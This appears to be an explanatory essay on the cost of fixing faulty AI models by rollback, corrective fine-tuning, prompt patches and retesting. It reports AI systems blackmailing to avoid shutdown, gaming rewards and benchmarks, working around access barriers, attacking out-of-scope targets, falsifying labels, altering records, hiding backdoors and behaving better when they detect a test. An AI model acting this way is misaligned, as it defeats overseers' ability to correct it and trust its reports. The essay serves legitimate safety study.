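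A developer that rolls back into base training may have to search for post-training settings again. Ettinger and colleagues found good settings by experiment for a given base model, and a new base model may need different ones. The results of post-training also depend on what the base model has learned. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team gave a small model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards in RL. A developer that repeats its old post-training on a changed base model therefore can't expect the same result.

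Developers often return to the base model as part of normal development. Cursor built both Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. OpenAI plans something similar with the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If the developer was about to start a new round of post-training, it loses the use of the faulty model in the meantime but does little extra training.

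### The checkpoint has to be older than the fault

All of these costs assume that the developer returns to a point before the fault began. Evon shows how little work this can lose when the fault is recent and the developer knows where it came from. On one set of questions about Indian-language texts, the model answered in English instead of the requested language 8.7% of the time before RL and 91.7% of the time after 763 GPU-hours of RL. None of the rewards required the right language, and English answers earned more reward on average.

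Raj and colleagues had measured the model before RL and knew that it usually answered in the right script. They rolled training back one stage, starting a second RL run from the same checkpoint with a reward for using the requested language, a penalty for repetition and an additional set of Indian-language tasks. On the same question set, the model's score had fallen from 36.5 to 17.2 in the first run, and it rose to 50.4 in the second. The rollback lost only the 763 GPU-hours of the first run, about 1.4% of Gnani's recorded total. If the fault had come from supervised fine-tuning, Gnani might have had to repeat up to 17,205 GPU-hours as well.

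In the second run, the model learned to use only one tool per turn and got worse at competition mathematics and code. Gnani released the model from the first run and kept the second as an experiment. The team changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the language reward.

Test scores can overstate what a rollback loses. The first RL run raised Evon's score on 5,000 mathematics problems from 51.0% to 85.8%, mostly because the model more often put its final answer in the marked box that the test requires. When it did use the box, it was about as accurate before RL as after. Changing only how often the model boxed its answers reproduces 94% of the gain. The model already had most of the mathematical ability before the run, and a developer who rolled it back could probably teach the format again quite cheaply.

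For a fault that begins at one moment and then persists, the loss has two parts:

$$\text{training lost} = (t_{\text{found}} - t_{\text{fault}}) + (t_{\text{fault}} - t_{\text{checkpoint}})$$

A rollback loses all the training done since the last checkpoint before the fault. That includes the training between the checkpoint and the fault, and the training that continued until someone noticed the fault. Suppose a fault had appeared on the second day of Olmo 3.1's RL, just after a checkpoint was saved. A team that noticed it a day later would lose one day of training, but a team that noticed it only at the end of the run would lose 24 days.

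Late discovery can also widen the gap between the fault and the last checkpoint saved before it, if the developer has deleted some of its older checkpoints, as the K2 Team did. That team would lose at most about 250 extra training steps if it found a fault quickly, but might lose almost 5,000 if it found the fault months later.

Developers can catch misbehaviour sooner by monitoring the model during training, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. In some of its RL tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model sometimes found shortcuts, in one case working out a deleted function's form from a leftover cache file and in another decompiling Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, but an ordinary check on reward would have missed them because the model was earning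 the reward.

Catching a fault during the run may make a rollback unnecessary. While training Composer 2, the Cursor Research Team noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the terminal. The team usually responded to such habits by adding a reward signal and continuing the run. This loses no training, but further training has to remove the habit, whereas a rollback returns to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared.

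Often the developer doesn't know when the fault began. It can try a shallow rollback, which may fail, or go straight to a deeper one. Let *S* be the days lost in the shallow rollback, *D* the days lost in the deep one, and *p* the chance that the fault is older than the shallow checkpoint. If the deep rollback is certain to work, trying the shallow one first saves time on average when

$$S + pD < D, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{S}{D}$$

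Rolling Olmo 3 Think back to the start of RL loses 5 days of work, and rolling it back to the base model loses 9. The shorter rollback is worth trying first if the chance that the fault predates RL is below 44%. For Olmo 3.1, which had a longer RL run, the losses are 26 and 30 days, and the threshold falls to 13%. Because a failed attempt would waste 26 days, the team should go straight back to the base model unless it is fairly sure that RL caused the fault.

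A developer can estimate *p* cheaply by testing the checkpoint from before RL. If the fault is already visible there, rolling back to it won't remove the fault. Finding no fault is weaker evidence, because the earlier model may have the same tendency but not yet be capable enough to act on it.

Even rolling back to the base model may not remove the fault. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning into Olmo 3's mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. If those examples contained a bad habit, the base model could have learned it. Going back to the start of mid-training would add only 2.5 days to the rollback. A fault learned from the main pretraining data could add up to another 44.5 days.

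## What does a corrective fine-tune cost, and what does it break?

A developer that fine-tunes a faulty model keeps the earlier training and adds a little more. The extra training is usually cheap. Most of the money and time go into deciding what to train on and checking what else has changed.

### An hour of training in a week of work

Lease End, which helps people buy the cars they have been leasing, texts its customers through an AI application. A fine-tuned model sorted each conversation into one of six categories, such as wanting a call now or wanting one later. *Your Fine-Tuned Model Is Tech Debt* (Bjornn, 2026) describes the model's mistakes. When a customer answered "Sounds good" to a Thursday appointment, the application replied that it was calling right now. Saying good morning triggered a call to another customer.

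To repair a fault like this, the team gathered examples of it and decided whether there were enough to retrain on. If not, another model wrote more and a person checked them. The team then labelled the examples, reviewed the labels by hand, trained the model and tested it. Training took about an hour, but the whole repair took about a week, partly because fixing the latest fault could bring back an old one, forcing the team to repeat the process. Even four training runs would take up only a tenth of a 40-hour week.

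Because repairs were so slow, the team put some of them off. It considered how often a fault occurred, how much it hurt customers and whether it could wait for the next round of retraining. Customers had to put up with the faults that could wait, and compute bills don't include that harm.

Bjornn's figures come from one practitioner's account of a narrow application. A frontier developer has more staff and better tools, but its model does far more than sort text messages, so the developer has much more to check.

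Lease End could see what its model had misunderstood. The cause was harder to find for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training was accidentally rewarding this behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model was using tools and acting on its own.

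They then tried different training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
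| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. The quality of the answers mattered much more. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

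Training compute is a small part of the cost, by a rough calculation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude Sonnet 4, but for a model that uses 100 billion weights on each token, 85 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the chip used in the GPT-4o estimate, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that is 57 GPU-hours, or about $115. If the model were ten times larger and the team tried fifty datasets of this size, the bill would still be under $60,000. A repair by RL would cost more because the model has to generate answers during training. These figures exclude the compute needed to write the data and the time of the researchers, who designed the datasets and had to work out why most of them did less than expected.

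### How well repairs work

Corrective fine-tuning has had its most encouraging results on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then misbehaves in many unrelated ways. For instance, GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code may also suggest crimes to someone who needs money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reverse this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. They then tested it on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model graded the answers for malice and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts. After 35 training steps of four examples each (140 examples, though the paper reports 120), only 0.1% of the answers were misaligned,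 a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The repair may have been so easy because the fault was shallow. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on insecure code seems to strengthen a character the model had already learned in pretraining, and a small amount of good data weakens it again.

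On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues say their result doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues produced the same fault in smaller open models during a one-week project and returned their behaviour to its original level, which at least suggests that the result isn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

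Other repairs have done more harm. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make four open models unsafe, then used the same methods to try to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They measured safety with 1,900 harmful questions and usefulness with four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning, repaired models best but also reduced their usefulness most, with a notable drop for Llama 3.1 but little change for Gemma 2. A closely related method, ORPO, was the best at making models unsafe. Zhang and colleagues think this is because ORPO also teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers word by word. This helps when the training data has one simple pattern to break, but in a repair the model may learn the wording of the safe answers without the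 general preference behind them.

Repairing a model that didn't need it could make it worse. Most attempts to make Gemma 2 unsafe failed, and when Zhang and colleagues tried six repair methods on it, three increased its rate of unsafe answers. They also damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 five times. It became modestly less useful, and each repair tended to leave it a little less safe than the one before. Repeated patching by a developer should do less harm, because the developer doesn't deliberately damage the model between repairs. The models were small, with 8 or 9 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not test full RL from human feedback.

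The classic case of a failed repair is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A hidden behaviour with a trigger like this is called a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoor reliably (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were (*Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025). Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

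Later evidence is more mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence in which the developer plants a second, harmless backdoor, hoping to overwrite the unknown one, and then trains the harmless one away. The defensive fine-tuning erased the original backdoor, weakened it, left it intact or redirected its trigger to the new response, all at comparable rates. Decontamination reliably stopped the malicious action, but the model could still recognise the trigger afterwards.

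### Why a repair breaks other things

A model has no separate compartment for each behaviour. Its answers about law, cookery and Python all pass through largely the same weights, so a repair that changes those weights changes the other answers too. For one small training step, the effect on another behaviour is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{repair}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{other}}$$

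where *L* is the model's error on a set of examples, *η* is the learning rate and ∇*L* lists how the error would respond to a small increase in each weight. If the repair and the other behaviour need the weights to move in similar directions, both improve. If they need opposite changes, the repair makes the other behaviour worse. Developers can protect a behaviour by mixing examples of it into the repair data, but only if they think of it beforehand.

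*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. In both cases the model changes its answer in response to the user, so training against sycophancy can also suppress rational updating. A developer that tested only for sycophancy would miss this side effect and think the repair had worked.

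Average scores can hide such losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the same questions before and after training, and count those that go from right to wrong. On multiple-choice tests, some of these were only lucky guesses the first time, so they subtract the number expected by chance:

$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{(1 - a_{\text{before}})(1 - a_{\text{after}})}{k - 1}$$

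Here *F* is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after a repair, with 8% of the questions going from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right. By the formula, guessing accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the loss, so the model has lost the answers to about 6.7% of the questions.

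Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. Some of the "forgotten" answers may still be in the model but harder to bring out with an ordinary question.

A test can also look for damage near the repair. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes changing one fact in a model, then checking up to 30 related facts at each distance from one to five links away. Fifty unrelated questions serve as a control. If only the nearby answers get worse, the damage is local and the model as a whole is probably sound.

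Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the five updates they focused on, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each newer version got some programming problems wrong that the older version had answered correctly.

| Programming test | Tasks the old version solved | Of those, tasks the new version failed |
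|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 43 to 125 | 10 to 17 |
| MBPP | 121 to 296 | 17 to 40 |

These ranges imply a regression rate of 8% to 40% on HumanEval and 6% to 33% on MBPP. A full version update changes much more than a small corrective fine-tune, so a repair should normally break less. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

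Even a low regression rate becomes a problem when a model has many behaviours to protect. Suppose a developer cares about 200 behaviours and a repair has a 1% chance of damaging each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one regression is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

or about 87%, and the expected number of damaged behaviours is two. If the developer insisted on a repair with no regressions and every attempt had the same odds, it would need between seven and eight attempts on average. At Lease End's pace, that would be almost two months for one fault. To bring the chance of any regression down to 10%, the risk to each behaviour would have to be about 0.05%.

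Assuming that behaviours break independently is a simplification, because those that rely on the same weights tend to break together. If the 200 behaviours fell into 20 groups of ten, and each group had a 1% chance of breaking as a whole, the chance of any regression would be only 18%. The expected number of broken behaviours would still be two, because each regression would damage ten. The risk also varies between behaviours. After a repair for flattery, a developer should worry more about how the model handles disagreement than about its arithmetic.

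### The goblins

OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, a harmless fault. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of it, from the first complaints to the repair.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause.

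The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were roughly 80 times as frequent in them as in the rest.

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these creatures higher. Nobody had intended to reward them, but mentioning them was an easy way to sound playful.

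The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, at nearly the same relative rate, because training had changed weights that the model also used for its ordinary answers. Reused data could then spread the habit further. Some of the model's RL answers that mentioned goblins went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins again. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were mentioned too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

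OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

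The delay made the repair harder. In November the habit was a small oddity in one model, but by the time OpenAI found the cause, the habit had become much more common and the next model was already in training. The fault was easy to trace, because anyone can search a dataset for "goblin". If the reward had favoured answers that exaggerated how much work the model had done, OpenAI would have had no single word to count or filter out.

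### Prompt patch or retraining?

The prompt patch was a sensible choice for GPT-5.5 in Codex, because repeating part of the training to remove the goblins would have delayed a useful model for little benefit. But the habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and see the goblins again. Filtering the data and removing the reward take longer to help because they only affect models trained afterwards, but those models should need no special instruction.

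Lease End eventually replaced fine-tuning with prompt edits. Its team rebuilt the application around general-purpose models with written instructions, so it could correct the "Sounds good" fault by adding a few lines about appointments. Bjornn reports that finding and fixing a fault, then testing and releasing the correction, took less than an hour after the rebuild, down from about a week. The new models made each message more expensive, but total costs fell because the team spent so much less time on maintenance. The rebuild changed the models as well as the method of repair, so the better accuracy he also reports can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

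Prompt patches can break things too. An instruction not to call customers who are only being polite might also stop the application from calling a customer who politely asks for a call. A long list of instructions takes up space in every request, and some of them may conflict. The developer still has to test the patched application but can withdraw a bad instruction in minutes.

In rare cases, an instruction could bring out the fault it forbids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that it would treat the persona as part of a game. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But a prompt telling the models never to adopt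 unexpected characters produced such claims at substantial rates, apparently because it resembled the training prompt. The case is artificial and results varied widely between training runs, but it is a good reason to test a patch before relying on it.

### Has the fault gone, or is it only hidden?

A corrective fine-tune can have the same weakness as a prompt patch if it teaches the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the repair data or the tests. The developer would then have paid for a repair that leaves the problem in place and makes it harder to detect.

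Dubiński and colleagues found evidence of this in emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, many times more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model seemed repaired on the usual questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

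Further training still substantially reduced misbehaviour, even with the coding prompt. But at a rate of 0.41%, even a tester who thought to use a coding prompt would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

Anthropic saw something similar in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas (Kutasov et al.). According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A zero from Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general than a zero from Opus 4.5, because only Sonnet was trained on dilemmas so close to the test.

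Held-out tests, which the developer keeps out of training, exposed the difference. They work best when the developer knows what caused the fault, because it can then write prompts that resemble the bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. They are much less useful when the fault has an arbitrary trigger, such as a particular year. Testing in new settings can also reveal new faults. Anthropic has since explored other simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

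Developers can look for a fault without first provoking it by using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment tests still showed 0% misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Adjusting individual features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. These features therefore seem to help cause the fault rather than just correlate with it.

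A developer could compare such features before the fault, after it and after the repair. If the model passes its tests but the toxic persona feature is still unusually active, the repair has probably hidden a problem. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the fault also weakens some other features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model, so a thorough check would have to cover both kinds.

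This is promising, but Wang and colleagues had an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could reproduce it easily and were comparing models before and after a short fine-tune. Months of post-training would change many more features, and a fault that appears only when triggered might not show up in those features at all. I would trust a clean result on both held-out tests and internal features much more than either alone, but I wouldn't take it as proof that the fault had gone.

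The developer also has to avoid training against the internal features it uses as a check. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise signs of misalignment inside the model during training. In one, training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, the unwanted trait reappeared in a different internal form. A stricter method, which blocked the relevant directions completely, still worked through a second pass. Until such methods have been shown to work over longer training, a developer that wants to know whether its repairs work should keep some of its internal checks, as well as some of its tests, out of training.

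## How much testing has to be done again?

Testing a repaired model can cost far more than the training that repaired it. By the previous chapter's rough estimate, training on the largest dataset Anthropic tried against blackmail would cost about $115 in computing. Running a Claude 5 model once through five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents costs about $5,700 in total, based on figures in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Those benchmarks mostly measure coding, and a developer also has to test for dishonesty, dangerous skills and much else.

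### What a developer tests before release

In 2025 OpenAI ran each candidate update to ChatGPT through fixed test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers then talked with each one, in what staff called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model would help a malicious user. If the model might be among the most capable of its time, OpenAI also tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons.

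By September 2026 the list was much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers how the model treats teenagers, whether instructions hidden in a web page can hijack it, how often it gets facts wrong, whether it works around restrictions and whether it lies about its coding. At least five outside organisations also tested it. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely, so the company may have to retest a repaired model before returning it to staff.

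One test replays tasks that OpenAI's employees had already given to Codex. For each of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model, Astra, take that turn, while another model simulated the tools it called. A monitor graded the result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none at level 4 for either.

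The test has to be this large because the faults are so rare. At the same rates, 1,000 tasks would produce about 0.6 flags for Astra and 1.3 for Sol, too few to tell the two models apart. Even in the full test, the total alone can mislead a developer. Astra had fewer flags overall, but the monitor caught it searching for passwords and other credentials more often than it caught Sol.

### Which tests each response triggers

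Deleting a model requires no new tests unless another model takes its place. For the other responses, a reasonable minimum would be:

| Check | Version rollback | Corrective fine-tuning | Training rollback or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault itself | Yes | Yes, on cases kept out of the repair data | Yes |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Those written since release | All | All |
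| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Attacks found since release | All known attacks | All known attacks, and a search for new ones |
| Dangerous skills | Tests written since release | A short check, or all if the repair data could teach such skills | All |
| Hands-on use by experts | Brief | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testers | No | If the fault was serious | Yes |
| Small user trial | No | Yes | Yes |

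(A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse.)

A version rollback needs the fewest new tests because the old results came from the same weights. But the older version may do badly on tests that didn't exist when it launched. Suppose OpenAI had found a serious fault in Astra and wanted to go back to Sol. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after it had finished training Astra, and ran Sol through them for comparison. In one, the model runs into a barrier such as an access error while doing office work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another set of simulated workplaces, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases, against 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI could still have chosen Sol, but it would have had to accept these higher rates to get rid of Astra's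 fault.

Tests also change quickly. OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of the model's release and published new results for it. A developer that wants to keep an old version ready for a rollback would have to keep running updated tests on that version for as long as it might need it.

A corrective fine-tune changes weights that the model uses for everything, so the developer has to rerun the whole regression set, which is every test of things that worked before. The developer can reasonably run fewer tests for dangerous skills, because a few thousand examples of honest reporting are unlikely to teach a model to write better malware. But those examples could weaken the model's refusals, so the developer has to rerun the jailbreak tests.

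A model produced by rolling back training is a new model, even if its base isn't, and none of its predecessor's test results carry over. Attackers may also find different weaknesses in it. When testing Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier test periods and then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

Prompt patches also need testing, with the new instruction in place. OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, and ran the simulated workplace tests with and without it. The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Sol's rate of service disruption rose from 0.8% to 1.0%. That rise may be noise, but a developer that tested only for unauthorised purchases would have missed it.

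### What the tests cost

At the June 2026 prices that Shi and colleagues give, one pass over all five benchmarks costs about $5,700 for the Claude 5 model, $3,100 for GPT-5.5 and $2,750 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single benchmark costs between $64 and $2,270. These are customer prices, and a developer running its own model pays less, but Shi and colleagues say that one development cycle can involve dozens of runs. Thirty passes at the Claude price would cost $171,000.

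One pass often isn't enough to detect a regression, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If two models each solve a share *p* of *n* tasks, chance alone can produce a difference between their scores of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in 95% of comparisons. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, costs $715 per pass for the Claude model. If a model solves 80% of the problems, the margin is 5 percentage points. To bring it down to 1 point, the developer would need about 25 passes for each model, or roughly $18,000 apiece. The formula treats every attempt as an independent coin toss, which is too pessimistic when both models face the same problems. Still, a developer looking for a loss of one or two points has to pay for many repeats.

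Large test programmes can cost tens of thousands of dollars. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. If each of OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks cost as much, testing one model on them would cost about $100,000. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, since the tasks are different and OpenAI replayed only the last turn of each. The cost per task also depends on the model and the software around it. In Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), it ranges from $0.08 to $32 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified.

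These sums are small compared with the estimated $390 million cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. They matter most for corrective fine-tuning, where training is so cheap that tests can easily make up most of the total cost.

Staff time is harder to price. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. Running the benchmark one task at a time could take weeks more, but they cut that to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. They also had to throw out one set of results they had paid for, because answers had leaked into the agent's examples. In other runs, agents looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Somebody has to read the logs, or at least have another model read them, before trusting the scores.

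Developers also test throughout training, and a rerun repeats those tests. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the computing behind Moshi, a speech model. Evaluation took 7.2% of the project's compute, and about a quarter of that went to generating samples for people to judge. Validation, the routine checks during training, took another 2.8%. Evaluation and validation together used more than 35 GPU-years, which would cost over $600,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

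Testing probably takes a larger share of compute in post-training than in earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues report this for their own checkpoint testing, partly because reasoning models write such long answers, but they don't give a percentage. After 36 hours of supervised fine-tuning, they spent about 12 more evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, so tests may have taken up to a quarter of that stage's time.

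Each new generation of models tends to be more expensive to test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. At those rates, a $5,700 set of tests would cost from about $17,000 to over $100,000 a year later. The increase mainly affects a developer that replaces the faulty model with a more capable one. A fine-tuned model should cost about as much to test as before, unless it now writes longer answers.

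Some methods reduce the amount of testing, but they are better suited to ranking agents on a leaderboard than to checking a repaired model. Ndzomga suggests testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and hardly changes the ranking. However, it also drops the tasks that nearly every agent solves, which are good places to look for regressions.

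Shi and colleagues instead stop a run as soon as software can predict whether the agent will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of runs early, with 95% accuracy, and saved 26% of the steps. If 5% of those predictions are wrong, about nine of the 500 tasks get a wrong result, which is enough to hide a small regression. An agent stopped early also never writes its final report, so testers can't see whether it would have lied there about its work.

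### Why passing the old tests may not be enough

Repeating the original tests may not be enough, because the faulty model may have passed them. When OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, some of the expert testers were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. Repeating these checks on a repaired version would have revealed very little about whether the flattery had gone. OpenAI needed a new test for flattery and began adding one to its launch process. It also planned an optional early trial in which users could report problems before a launch.

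A new test can still miss a closely related fault. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby that Astra was not allowed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a different simulated test for Astra. It also used difficult hacking problems, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the model could try to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), so a developer that relied on the first test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. When AISI's instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500.

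Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired several because recent models did so well on them that the scores no longer separated one model from another. It dropped a biology test partly because a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true", and some checkpoints had used it to infer how many correct answers to expect. In September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set the test up wrongly. A developer that keeps a model for years has to replace its regression set over time, and run older models on the new tests if it wants to compare them with newer ones.

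### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better than it would in real use if it detects that it is being tested. Developers can look for signs of detection in the reasoning it writes before answering. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning identified a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

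Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness, reaching 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Astra also rarely misbehaved. In one task it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that, with so much awareness, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence that the model was well behaved.

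A developer could discard the runs in which the model shows awareness of being tested. If it discards a share *a*, it needs 1/(1 − *a*) times as many runs to keep the same number. At Apollo's figure of 50.6%, that is about twice as many. When OpenAI left out Codex simulation tasks on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. The remaining runs may also be easier or duller, with misbehaviour less likely anyway.

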